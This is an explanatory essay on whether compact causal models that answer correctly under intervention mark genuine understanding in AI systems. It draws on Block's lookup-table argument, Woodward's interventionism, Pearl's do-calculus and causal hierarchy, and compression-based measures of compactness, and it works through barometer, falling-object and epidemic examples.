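# Compact causal models and what-if tests as criteria for genuine understanding

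## What the criterion says and where it comes from

Researchers who build or assess artificial intelligence (AI) often have to judge whether a system understands a domain or only matches patterns in it. One common criterion is that an agent understands a domain when it has a compact causal model of it that still gives right answers after something in the domain has changed. A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes and chance. Pattern matching, which means answering from correlations or resemblance to past cases, should fail once the domain has changed.

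*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented example to show what such a criterion has to settle. Two systems predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a table of observed distances, and EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. On one assessment LOOK-UP gives the right distance for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for only 76%, because its formula ignores air friction. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode agree on every fact about both systems but judge them differently. Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects because it scores higher. Dr Decode prefers EQUATION because its formula captures something about how the distances come about.

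The difference between the two systems is clearer when conditions change. On the Moon, g is about 1.6 metres per second squared instead of 9.8. EQUATION needs one new number, and its answer for a two-second fall drops from 19.6 metres to 3.2. LOOK-UP needs a whole new table. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, they include the air resistance that made the table more accurate than EQUATION. Pumping the air out of the room makes those entries wrong and EQUATION exact. If the room is filled with water, both systems fail, because even EQUATION, the better of the two, has a variable for gravity but none for drag.

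### Three conditions, three impostors

The criterion has three conditions, each of which rules out a different kind of agent that only appears to understand. The agent must have an internal model of the domain, the model must be compact, and it must give correct answers under intervention, when someone sets a variable from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes.

Requiring an internal model excludes programs that rely on a bag of tricks. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitates a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code. It searches each remark for key words and ranks them. "Father" outranks "everybody", so a user who types that her father is afraid of everybody gets a stock reply about fathers. Nothing in the program represents a father or fear, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she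 could talk to it in private. Requiring compactness alone would not exclude the program, because it is so short.

The criterion requires compactness to exclude lookup tables, which store separate answers with no rule connecting them. Requiring right answers under intervention would not exclude a table, because someone could always add rows for new conditions, such as those on the Moon. Whether a table counts as an internal model is partly a matter of definition, and a test of size avoids that dispute.

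The intervention condition excludes compact rules that only summarize a correlation. "When the barometer falls, expect a storm" is short enough for a forecaster to remember, and it predicts well from observational data, meaning data recorded without anyone intervening. But if someone pushes the barometer's needle down by hand, the rule wrongly predicts a storm.

### Explanation as an answer to "what if?"

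The intervention condition comes from the philosophy of science, mostly from James Woodward. A review of *Making Things Happen*, his main book on the subject, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews dates his first paper on scientific explanation to 1979 and summarizes his view as holding that the possibility of intervention is essential to both causation and explanation. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) summarizes the basic idea, which is that causal information explains because people can use it to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Woodward (2000) adds that the manipulation need only be possible in principle. For example, a theory of the tides should correctly predict what the sea would do if the Moon were moved, even though nobody can move it.

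Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give the account a definite form. An explanation states the values of some variables X₁, …, Xₙ, states a generalization Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ), and derives the value of Y. The generalization need not be a law of nature, and it may have exceptions. It does have to keep holding under at least some interventions that would change Y. Their example is the height of a plant:

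height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertilizer + U

Here U stands for unknown sources of error. The formula explains the plant's height, though not deeply, if changing the water by ΔX₁ and the fertilizer by ΔX₂ would actually change the height by about a₁ΔX₁ + a₂ΔX₂. It fails if a gardener gives the plant the whole season's water on the last day. Using a separate water variable for each week would fix this, and the new formula would hold under more interventions.

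On this view, a generalization is deeper if it holds under a wider range of interventions. Galileo's law of free fall, h = 4.9t² in metres and seconds, works for modest heights on Earth but fails on Mars. Newton's laws yield a version that includes the planet's mass and radius, which Galileo treated as background, so one can ask how changing them would affect the fall.

Hitchcock and Woodward also construct a law that behaves much like a lookup table. Take Galileo's law and add a term that vanishes at a few chosen heights, say 5, 10 and 20 metres:

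h + (h − 5)(h − 10)(h − 20) = 4.9t²

At those three heights the added product is zero and the law gives the right time. At 7 metres it gives 4.2 seconds, when the true time is about 1.2. Hitchcock and Woodward deny that the law explains anything, even though it gives correct answers to some what-if questions. They compare it to a broken watch that is exactly right twice a day. They therefore require a generalization to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values, which rules out a sparse table. A table with a row for every measurable height would still meet this requirement in practice, which is one reason to require compactness as well.

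Their paper anticipates the disagreement over LOOK-UP and EQUATION. They point out that accuracy and depth can compete, and that in biology and the social sciences a shallow generalization drawn directly from the data is often more accurate within its own domain than the deeper theory. By their criterion, Dr Decode is right about which system explains more, even though LOOK-UP scores seven points higher.

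In *External representations and scientific understanding*, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski (2015) extend the what-if account from what makes something an explanation to what it takes for a person to understand. They combine it with the view that a model represents by virtue of the inferences it supports. On their view, understanding a phenomenon is being able to draw correct what-if inferences about it. They also treat modelling as extended cognition, thinking that takes place partly in things outside the head, such as diagrams and simulations.

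That last point is hard to reconcile with the word "internal" in the criterion. An engineer may be able to answer every what-if question about a bridge with her simulation open and very few with it closed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) takes from John Greco a distinction between the object of understanding, which is the thing understood, such as the street plan of Midtown Manhattan, and the vehicle, which is whatever represents it, such as a map. Being internal and being compact are properties of the vehicle, whereas right answers under intervention depend on how well the vehicle fits its object. Work in the what-if tradition discusses fit at length but places little weight on where the vehicle is, and the requirement that it be internal comes from elsewhere.

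### Block's table machine

Block's 1981 paper defends psychologism, his name for the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He argues against an improved version of the Turing test. In the original test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell them apart. The improved version defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be", so the judge's cleverness no longer matters.

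Block's counterexample is a machine that converses from a stored table. In his example, programmers have written out every possible one-hour typed conversation in which one party comes across as an ordinary sensible person. The list is finite because only so many characters can be typed in an hour. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that opens with it and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with all three lines so far and prints the fourth. It continues this way for the full hour without a mistake. Block argues that all the intelligence on display belongs to the programmers. John McCarthy had mentioned the idea in passing in 1956, but Block was the first to treat it thoroughly.

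Block wrote about intelligence, but his argument also applies to understanding. The machine would answer what-if questions too, because its table includes conversations in which sensible people answer them. No written test of an hour or less can expose it. Anyone who thinks the machine understands nothing has to appeal to what is inside it.

That appeal need not be human-centred. Block imagines Martians who behave as humans do but whose psychology works on quite different engineering principles, and he says that denying them intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". The criterion is compatible with his view, because it rules out a lookup table without requiring a causal model to take the form it takes in people.

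Nobody will build the full machine. A vocabulary of a thousand words yields 10⁶⁰ strings of twenty words, and even if only a tiny fraction of them make sense, no device could store the conversations built from them. The practical worry is a partial table, because a language model's training data may contain the test items or items made the same way. This contamination can make the model work somewhat like LOOK-UP on that test.

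### Two tests from the rationalist community

The rationalist community, a loose network of writers and readers around the website LessWrong, reached similar ideas for a different reason. Its members wanted checks that people could run on their own beliefs.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Truly Part Of You*, proposes this test: "How would I regenerate this knowledge if it were deleted from my mind?" A program that has only recorded "seven plus six is thirteen" cannot recover the fact after a deletion until a human enters it again, whereas a program that can add can compute it. The test gets stricter as more knowledge is deleted. Yudkowsky thinks he could re-prove the Pythagorean theorem if he lost every proof of it. He is less sure he would notice the theorem if he lost the theorem too, and he leaves open whether he could reinvent the notion of proof.

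In his last example, the test is close to an intervention. A shepherd drops a pebble into a bucket whenever a sheep leaves the fold and takes one out whenever a sheep returns. An apprentice who thinks this is magic can follow the routine, but if he accidentally drops in an extra pebble, he doesn't know what to do. He has never seen the routine go wrong, and only someone who knows why it works can say how to fix it.

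On the post's LessWrong page, a commenter called Nominull raised a good objection. He memorizes as little as possible and derives the rest, so his knowledge is already compressed, and deleting pieces at random would soon make it unrecoverable. Regeneration needs redundancy, which compression removes. EQUATION can use its formula to restore any one deleted answer, but if the exponent in t² is deleted, nothing left in the system can restore it. The regeneration test is therefore fair to a compact model only when it deletes things the model can derive and leaves the core intact.

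In *Gears in understanding*, Valentine (2017) describes models as made of gears to the extent that their variables constrain one another tightly. He offers three tests for this property but doubts that the list is complete.

1. Does the model pay rent, in the sense of telling its holder what to expect? If so, and if it turned out false, how much else could the holder infer from the failure, and how precisely?
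2. How incoherent is it to suppose that the model is accurate and yet that a given variable has a different value?
3. If the holder knew that the model was accurate but forgot the value of one variable, could he or she derive it again?

Valentine's first example is a closed box with a gear showing at each end. When someone turns the left gear, an onlooker can't tell which way the right gear will turn. With the lid off and all the gears visible, the onlooker can see that only one direction is possible. If another person reports the opposite direction, either that person or the onlooker's model is wrong, however many people agree with the report. The second example is a pupil who adds 25 and 18 and carries the 1 because the teacher said so. He gets 43, but he can easily imagine a world where the method works without carrying the 1, and if he forgot the rule he could not work it out again.

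These tests are good at exposing isolated facts but weaker as tests of causal understanding. Valentine deliberately treats accuracy as a separate virtue, so a tightly connected false theory can do well on all three. The tests also don't identify the direction of causation. A person who knows exactly how air pressure and a barometer reading are related can derive either from the other, and would find it incoherent for only one to change. She passes the tests but may still believe that pushing the needle brings rain. Detecting that mistake requires Woodward's question about what happens when someone intervenes from outside the system.

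### Is the model the understanding, or the ability?

The sources so far disagree about what understanding is. Chen and colleagues sort accounts of machine understanding into two main families. On model-based accounts, understanding consists in a system's internal properties, such as its representations or algorithms. On ability-based accounts, it consists in what the system can do, such as make predictions, solve problems or answer counterfactual questions. Dr Decode holds a model-based view and Dr Benchmark an ability-based one.

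Because of this difference, Dr Decode treats a test score as evidence about M, the hypothesis that the system has the right internal model. A score s multiplies the odds on M by P(s | M) / P(s | not M), the probability of that score if the system has the model divided by its probability if it does not. If the system could get the same score using shortcuts, surface features that happen to predict the right answer, the ratio is close to 1 and the score is almost no evidence either way. A higher score can even be evidence against M. For example, if the bare formula is known to get 76% on this assessment, a score of 83% suggests that the system is using something other than the bare formula.

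Dr Benchmark counts the right answers as part of understanding itself, because being able to predict falls includes being able to predict these falls, which the system has just done. Even he should not equate understanding with the score, though. Researchers who run a benchmark nearly always want to attribute an ability that extends beyond its items, and the score is again only evidence of that wider ability. For example, if both systems are given a time that is missing from the table, EQUATION can answer and LOOK-UP cannot. Someone who holds an ability-based account and cares about generalization can therefore favor EQUATION without examining the inside of either system.

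Suppose a language model scores 95% on a test, and the questions turn out to have been in its training data. On a model-based account, the score is then almost no evidence of understanding, because memory explains it as well as a causal model would. On an ability-based account, the language model can still answer those questions, but its score is no longer a good reason to expect it to answer others.

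A problem for internal-model accounts is that someone can have a model and fail to use it properly. Chen and colleagues imagine someone whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it, and most people would hesitate to say that this person understands the law. A problem for ability-based accounts is deciding how far an observed performance extends. EQUATION's success in a vacuum could show some understanding of falling objects in general, or only of medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum.

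The causal-model criterion is partly model-based, because it requires a compact internal model, and partly ability-based, because it requires right answers under intervention. A written test of what-if questions measures the second requirement directly but the first only indirectly, and many overblown claims about language models come from treating such a test as settling both. The criterion omits two further requirements that Chen and colleagues discuss, the right causal history and the right subjective experience. It does not need to include a feeling of understanding, which Henk de Regt argued is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

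### Making a claim precise

Chen and colleagues offer a five-step procedure for claims of the form "S understands T", where S is a system and T a target. An invented but typical example is the claim "Language models understand epidemics", based on one model's 90% score on a public-health exam.

1. Specify the system. "Language models" names a whole class, and the exam tested one member of it. So S is a single trained model, in a stated version, with its weights frozen and no tools. If the model could run an epidemic simulator, S would be the model together with the simulator, and the causal model might well sit in the simulator.

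2. Specify the target. "Epidemics" covers everything from virology to public panic. A workable T is the way in which contacts and vaccination affect an outbreak in an evenly mixed population. In the simplest textbook model, if each case infects R₀ others when nobody is immune, an outbreak cannot take off once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune.

3. Choose the notion of understanding. Under the causal-model criterion it is a hybrid: a compact internal model that relates contacts, immunity and spread, and right answers when someone changes one of them. No particular history or experience is necessary.

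4. Check the claim against the evidence, and narrow it or gather more. Exam questions mostly test recall of textbook facts, and the model may have seen them in training. Better items would describe an invented disease and then intervene. With R₀ at 3, two thirds of the population must be immune; if a lockdown halves everyone's contacts, R₀ falls to 1.5 and one third is enough. Good answers to many such items would support the ability half of the claim. They would be indirect evidence for the internal model, which nobody has yet looked for. This step may send the assessor back to the system or the target.

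5. State the claim. If the new items go well, it might read: "Without tools, this version of the model correctly works out how changes in contacts and vaccination alter an outbreak in an evenly mixed population; whether it does so from a compact causal model is not known."

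## Writing the domain down as a causal model

A tester who asks what-if questions needs correct answers to grade the responses against. An experiment can sometimes supply them, but more often the tester writes the domain down as a causal model and computes them, as with the epidemic questions. The computed answers are only as good as the model, and some may depend on assumptions that no data can check.

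### Equations, arrows and interventions

The usual format is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as having four parts:

- a set U of background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- a set V of variables that the model explains;
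- a function for each variable in V, which computes its value from its direct causes in V and from some of the background variables;
- a probability distribution P(U) over the background variables.

All the randomness in the model comes from the background variables U. Once these have values, the functions determine every other variable. No variable may cause itself, even indirectly, so one can always solve the equations in order.

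The barometer and the storm make a small domain with three variables. Pressure is low with probability 0.3 and otherwise high. The barometer falls with probability 0.9 under low pressure and 0.1 under high pressure. A storm comes with probability 0.8 under low pressure and 0.1 under high. One way to write this as equations uses three independent random numbers between 0 and 1:

- pressure is low if U₁ < 0.3;
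- the barometer falls if U₂ < 0.9 when pressure is low, or if U₂ < 0.1 when it is high;
- a storm comes if U₃ < 0.8 when pressure is low, or if U₃ < 0.1 when it is high.

U₂ stands for everything apart from pressure that can affect the needle, such as a sticky spring, and U₃ for everything else that affects the weather.

The model's graph has an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the second's equation. In this example, the graph is barometer ← pressure → storm. A dashed double-headed arrow joins two variables if they share a background variable or have correlated background variables. The graph shows only which variables depend on which, and omits the numbers. Its assumptions are its missing arrows. For example, leaving out an arrow from barometer to storm means claiming that the needle has no direct influence on the weather.

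An intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. For example, do(barometer falls) removes the second equation, and with it the arrow from pressure to the barometer, but keeps the equations for pressure and storms. A real manipulation counts as this intervention only if it also leaves the other equations unchanged. Pushing the needle down with a finger qualifies. Carrying the barometer up a mountain also lowers the reading, but it doesn't qualify because it changes the weather that the observer will meet.

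### Seeing, doing and imagining

Consider 1,000 days on which nobody touches the barometer. Pressure is low on 300 of them and the barometer falls on 270 of those. It also falls on 70 of the 700 high-pressure days, which makes 340 falls in all. Storms follow on 216 of the 270 days and on 7 of the 70. Therefore

P(storm | barometer falls) = 223 / 340 = 0.656.

Now suppose that someone holds the needle down on all 1,000 days. Pressure is still low on 300 of them, with 240 storms, and high on 700, with 70 storms. Therefore

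P(storm | do(barometer falls)) = 310 / 1,000 = 0.31.

The two figures differ because pressure is probably low on days with a natural fall (270 of 340, or 79%), while a forced fall gives no information about pressure. Bareinboim and colleagues give a similar example with two dice. Learning that the dice sum to 2 makes it certain that they are equal, but if a player announces a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the chance that they are equal stays at one in six.

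In other domains an intervention can reverse the association. In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. If everyone took it, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The drug looks effective because physicians give it mainly to patients with a symptom found only in people naturally resistant to the disease, who usually survive anyway.

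Pearl sorts questions into three levels by what is needed to answer them. The levels are association, written P(y | x); intervention, written P(y | do(x)); and the counterfactual, written P(yₓ | x′, y′). The last is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

| Level | Activity | Question about the barometer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | The barometer has fallen. How likely is a storm? | 0.656 |
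| Intervention | Doing | Someone pushes the needle down. How likely is a storm? | 0.31 |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | The barometer fell and a storm came. How likely is it that the storm would have come if someone had held the needle up? | 1 |

What-if questions belong to the second and third levels, and several benchmarks for language models sort their items by level. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, points out that a model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, but that observational data, however plentiful, do not in general determine what an intervention would do.

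### Three rules for removing a "do"

The figure of 0.31 came from the full model, but a tester often has only a graph and some observational data. Pearl's do-calculus, published in 1995, consists of three rules that can turn an expression containing do into one the tester can estimate from that data.

The rules depend on when a graph guarantees that two variables are independent. They are independent given the known variables if those variables block every path between them, in which case the known variables are said to separate the two. A path can follow arrows in either direction. Knowing the value of a variable on a path blocks it, unless two arrows on the path meet head to head at that variable. A head-to-head meeting blocks the path until the value of that variable or one of its effects is known. For example, the rolls of two dice are independent until someone reveals their sum.

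Let X, Y, Z and W be disjoint sets of variables, and let (Y ⊥ Z | X, W) mean that X and W separate Y from Z. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) names the rules of do-calculus after what they insert, delete or exchange.

1. Insertion or deletion of observations. Once X and W are fixed or known, an observation of Z can be dropped if it carries no further news about Y:
P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if (Y ⊥ Z | X, W) after deleting all arrows into X.

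2. Exchange of actions and observations. Setting Z has the same effect on one's expectations as seeing Z if Z and Y are connected only through what Z causes:
P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if (Y ⊥ Z | X, W) after deleting all arrows into X and all arrows out of Z.

3. Insertion or deletion of actions. Setting Z can be ignored if it has no way of affecting Y:
P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if (Y ⊥ Z | X, W) after deleting all arrows into X and all arrows into those members of Z from which no chain of arrows leads to W. (Look for such chains once the arrows into X are gone.)

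All three rules apply to the barometer. The first gives P(storm | barometer falls, pressure low) = P(storm | pressure low) = 0.8, because knowing the pressure blocks the only path between barometer and storm. The second gives P(storm | do(pressure low)) = 0.8 as well, because deleting the arrows out of pressure leaves pressure connected to nothing.

The third rule gives the answer for the needle. Take Z to be the barometer and Y the storm, and leave X and W empty. Deleting the arrow into the barometer leaves it with no arrows at all, so it is separated from the storm and

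P(storm | do(barometer falls)) = P(storm) = 0.31.

Anyone can get this figure by counting storms in the records, without measuring the pressure. A forecaster who expects a storm after pushing the needle has, in effect, used the second rule where it does not apply. The barometer has no outgoing arrows to delete, so the path through pressure stays open, and observing a reading cannot be substituted for setting it.

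### When an effect is identifiable

An effect is identifiable from a graph and a kind of data if all models that have that graph and produce the same data also give the same effect. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* reports two proofs from 2006 that the rules of do-calculus are complete for this purpose. If no sequence of the rules removes the do-operator, the effect is not identifiable, and collecting more data of the same kind will not help.

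When the model includes and the data record every common cause, all intervention effects are identifiable, and Bareinboim and colleagues give a formula for them. Write the joint probability as a product with one factor for each variable given its direct causes, then strike out the factor for the variable that the intervention sets. For the weather the product is

P(pressure) × P(barometer | pressure) × P(storm | pressure).

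Striking out the middle factor and adding up over the two pressures gives 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31 once more.

Hidden common causes can spoil this. Suppose that nobody has measured the pressure and that the graph allows both an arrow from barometer to storm and a hidden common cause of the two. On 223 days in 1,000 the barometer fell and a storm came, and on 117 it fell without a storm. Forcing it to fall would have changed nothing on those days. On the other 660 days the barometer did not fall, and the records don't show what a forced fall would have done. The probability of a storm when the barometer is forced to fall could therefore be anything from 0.223 to 0.883. The same records gave exactly 0.31 with the earlier graph, mainly because that graph had no arrow from barometer to storm.

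### A rival model with the same records

Such assumptions are needed because a wrong model can fit the same records. Suppose a rival model in which the barometer causes storms. The barometer falls on 34% of days for no recorded reason, and a storm follows with probability 0.656 after a fall and 0.132 otherwise. Both models predict a fall and a storm on 22.3% of days, a fall alone on 11.7%, a storm alone on 8.7% and neither on 57.3%, so more records of the barometer and storms would not distinguish them. But in the rival the storm's equation contains the barometer, so P(storm | do(barometer falls)) is 0.656.

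Measuring the pressure rules out the model in which pressure affects storms only through the barometer. In that model, among days when the barometer falls, storms would be equally common at low and high pressure, but they occur on 80% of the low-pressure days and 10% of the high-pressure days. Measuring the pressure does not rule out barometer → pressure → storm, in which a falling needle lowers the pressure. If pressure is low with probability 0.794 after a fall and 0.045 otherwise, this model reproduces the full records of all three variables. It still predicts a storm with probability 0.656 when someone pushes the needle down. People reject this model because they know from outside the records how barometers are built.

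### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this situation is typical. They say that a higher level collapses to a lower one, for a given model, if every model with the same lower-level answers also has the same higher-level answers. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost all structural causal models, no level collapses. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has probability zero of being one. Answering questions at one level therefore generally requires knowledge at that level or above.

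The qualification matters only for the step from interventions to counterfactuals. The step from association to intervention has no exceptions, since every model has a rival with the same observational data and different intervention effects. Exceptions at the higher step are easy to construct. For example, if X is a coin flip and Y copies X, experiments settle every counterfactual about them. Engineers build deterministic parts like this, so a tester who works with logic circuits may meet the exceptions often, regardless of their measure.

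*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion with a different notion of smallness. It shows that the models in which collapse occurs form a meager set, meaning that they are topologically negligible. It then uses a known link between topology and statistical testing to show that no statistical test could verify any assumption strong enough to yield counterfactuals from experiments in general. This holds even when the variables' order in time is known.

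Neither result makes causal inference impossible. Both concern data without further assumptions, and the barometer's graph has already shown how much a few missing arrows can add. (Whether the theorem limits systems trained on text, which includes reports of experiments, is a separate dispute.)

*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures what observational data leaves out by counting the extra bits that someone who knows all the observational probabilities would need to state the effects of interventions. One example is equivalent to a set of lamps in which a coin flip decides whether the first lamp is on and each remaining lamp copies the one directly upstream of it. The lamps always match, so the records look the same however they are wired. Ten lamps can be wired in 10⁹ ways, so specifying the wiring takes about 30 bits. Switching a lamp off by hand reveals which lamps are downstream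 of it, because only those always go dark with it. With denser wiring, the gap can grow with the square of the number of variables. It shrinks to a constant if the graph is known, the noise terms are independent and every combination of values has some chance of occurring.

### Counterfactuals in three steps

Answering a counterfactual question with a full model takes three steps: abduction, action and prediction. The counterfactual question in the table was whether a storm that followed a falling barometer would still have come if someone had held the needle up.

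1. Abduction: use what happened to update the background variables. The fall and the storm raise the probability of low pressure that day to 216/223, or 97%. They also restrict U₃ to values that would produce a storm at that day's pressure.
2. Action: replace the barometer's equation with "the barometer does not fall".
3. Prediction: run the new equations with the updated background variables. Pressure and U₃ are as they were and the barometer is not in the storm's equation, so the storm comes with certainty.

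Without the abduction step, the answer would be 0.31, the forecast for a new day on which someone holds the needle up. But the counterfactual is about a particular day when there was a storm.

Some other answers, unlike this one, depend on how chance enters the equations. Suppose pressure was low and a storm came. How likely would a storm have been if pressure had been high? In the equations above, abduction leaves U₃ uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.8, and action sets pressure to high. A storm then requires U₃ < 0.1, so its probability is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125.

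The model could instead produce a storm under high pressure when U₃ is at least 0.9, rather than below 0.1. The probability of such a storm would still be 0.1, so every record and experiment would come out as before. But U₃ was below 0.8 on the day in question, which would rule out a storm under high pressure, so the answer would become 0. If low-pressure and high-pressure storms instead depended on independent random numbers, the answer would be 0.1.

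More generally, let q be the share of days on which a storm would come under either pressure. Since high pressure would bring a storm on only 10% of days, q lies between 0 and 0.1. The counterfactual probability is q/0.8, so it lies between 0 and 0.125. Even an experimenter who could control the pressure could set only one value each day, so she could measure the 0.8 and the 0.1 but not q.

Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, make the same point about clinical trials. Randomization reveals the distribution of outcomes under each treatment, but not their joint distribution, which describes how the two outcomes are related in the same person. An extra assumption can determine the joint distribution, and one they discuss is monotonicity. For the weather, this would mean that low pressure never prevents a storm that would have come under high pressure.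 Under this assumption, q is 0.1 and the answer is exactly 0.125.

The range can be wider. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a treatment that leaves the survival rate at one half in every experiment. No trial can distinguish between two explanations for this. The treatment may do nothing, in which case a patient who took it and died would have died anyway. Or it may save half of all patients and kill the other half, in which case he would certainly have lived without it.

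A tester who accepts only 0.125 as the answer to the pressure question is therefore relying on an assumption the question doesn't state. A system that answers 0.1 has made a different assumption, which the question doesn't rule out. The tester can add monotonicity to the question, accept the range, or ask only counterfactuals like the one about the needle.

### Choosing interventions that separate rivals

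A question can distinguish two models only if they imply different answers to it, and many natural questions about the weather don't meet this condition. The three candidate models in the table below agree on all observational data about pressure, barometer and storms.

| Candidate | P(storm) after do(barometer falls) | P(storm) after do(pressure low) | P(barometer falls) after do(pressure low) |
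|---|---|---|---|
| barometer ← pressure → storm | 0.31 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| barometer → pressure → storm | 0.656 | 0.8 | 0.34 |
| storm → pressure → barometer | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.9 |

Setting the pressure and watching the other two variables would distinguish all three candidates, but nobody can set the pressure of the atmosphere. Pushing the needle is easy, but it can rule out only the second candidate. The test must also be repeated, because storms are a matter of chance. In 20 forced falls, we would expect about 6 storms if the first or third candidate is right and about 13 if the second is.

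*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure. It starts with all the candidate models that fit the observations, a list of allowed interventions, and the cost of each. Each step runs an allowed intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree, by default the cheapest, and discards those that the result contradicts. The procedure stops when no allowed intervention within a set cost separates the remaining candidates. If the true model was on the original list, every remaining candidate agrees with it on every allowed intervention within that cost.

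The procedure is designed to reach agreement and may never identify the true model. If the tester can move only the needle, the procedure stops without ruling out either the first or the third candidate. The tester then knows the correct answer to every question about pushing the needle but cannot mark answers to questions about changing the pressure.

The guarantee fails if the true model is not on the list. Sometimes the results reveal this by eliminating every candidate, but sometimes a wrong candidate survives. Khanzadeh and colleagues tried the method on neural networks that read images of three handwritten digits, in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. When the experimenters edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels 26% of the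 time. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify what a network was responding to. But where a network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, certificates for interventions on that unit could be wrong without warning. Twenty further interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of those false certificates. Testers should therefore reserve some random interventions as a check, including ones for which all the candidates predict the same result.

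### When experts dispute the graph

In a real domain, the candidate graphs often come from experts who disagree. Data can settle part of the dispute, because missing arrows have testable consequences. The graph barometer ← pressure → storm implies that among days with the same pressure, barometer and storm are unrelated. If they are related in the records, that graph is wrong. Such checks cannot distinguish between the three candidates in the table, which all imply the same independence. Pearl notes that a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables has no testable consequences of this kind, so an effect computed from it rests entirely on the graph's assumptions.

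If two experts disagree only about whether an arrow or a hidden common cause exists, drawing it is safer, because an extra arrow allows an influence without requiring one. However, fewer effects are then identifiable, and an exact value of 0.31 may become a range from 0.223 to 0.883. This approach does not work when the experts disagree about an arrow's direction, since drawing both arrows would create a loop.

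For those disputes, the tester can compute each answer under every remaining graph. If all the graphs give the same answer, the question is safe to use whichever expert is right. For example, all three candidates in the table give a 0.656 probability of a storm after an untouched barometer falls, though that question is only about association. If the answers differ and a feasible experiment could tell the graphs apart, running it is better than taking a vote among the experts.

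People who have to act can use a similar filter. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, study an agent that knows only a class of graphs that observational data cannot distinguish. Their algorithm looks for sets of variables where intervening could be the best choice in at least one of those graphs, so the agent need not test the other sets. With the numbers used here, someone who wanted fewer storms could rule out holding the needle up. Even if the needle did control the pressure, holding it up would leave a 13.2% chance of a storm, while keeping the pressure high directly would leave 10%.

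When no experiment is feasible, the tester can state the disputed graph in the question: "Suppose that pressure moves the needle and the needle has no effect on pressure." The question then has a definite answer, but a system that gets it right has shown that it can reason from a causal model it was given, which is weaker evidence that it already had one of its own.

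## Measuring whether a model is compact

A lookup table with enough rows can pass any finite test, just as Block's machine would answer an hour of questions using stored conversations. A test score alone can't show whether a model uses a table or a rule, so the criterion also limits the model's size.

A model's size is evidence because few sets of answers have short descriptions. Suppose a test asks for 1,000 fall distances, each written in 16 bits, for a total of 16,000 bits. There are 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers but fewer than 2³³⁰¹ descriptions of 3,300 bits or less, so fewer than one set in 2¹²⁶⁹⁹ has a description that short. If a system of 3,300 bits or less gives all the right answers, the answers must follow some regularity. This is a reason to expect the system to answer further questions correctly, as long as the regularity covers them too.

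### Comprehension as compression

Chaitin (2002) argues in *On the intelligibility of the universe* that "comprehension is compression". He treats a scientific theory as a computer program that calculates the observations, and he prefers the smaller of two programs that calculate the same ones. On this view, a theory as long as its data explains nothing, because any data have a theory of that length. Chaitin traces the point to Leibniz, who wrote in 1686 that the world would have conformed to some general order however God had made it.

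Chaitin deliberately ignores how long a program takes to run, so his best theory may be far too slow to use. He also admits that the emphasis on simplicity may reveal more about people than about the universe. The Bactra Review of *The Computational Beauty of Nature* objects that he accepts too few kinds of description. His programs must reproduce the data exactly, including any noise, and scientists seldom want that.

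In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that a pattern can be real even when the data are noisy. He prints six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program produced them all by alternating ten black dots and ten white dots along each row, with more random noise in some frames than in others. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88, …" takes far fewer if the exceptions are few. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone can find that description. In the noisiest frame, listing the exceptions takes at least as many bits as the pattern saves.

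The length of the description depends on the code used for the exceptions. If a quarter of the 900 dots are wrong, giving a 10-bit position for each of the 225 exceptions takes 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 needed to record every dot directly. A better code uses the fact that three quarters of the dots are right. It needs about 0.81 bits per dot, or 730 bits, plus a few dozen for the pattern. The bars are therefore a real pattern in such a frame, even though listing each exception's position doesn't save any bits. Dennett adds that people often don't care which dots are wrong, and then "bars with 25% noise" is a sufficient description.

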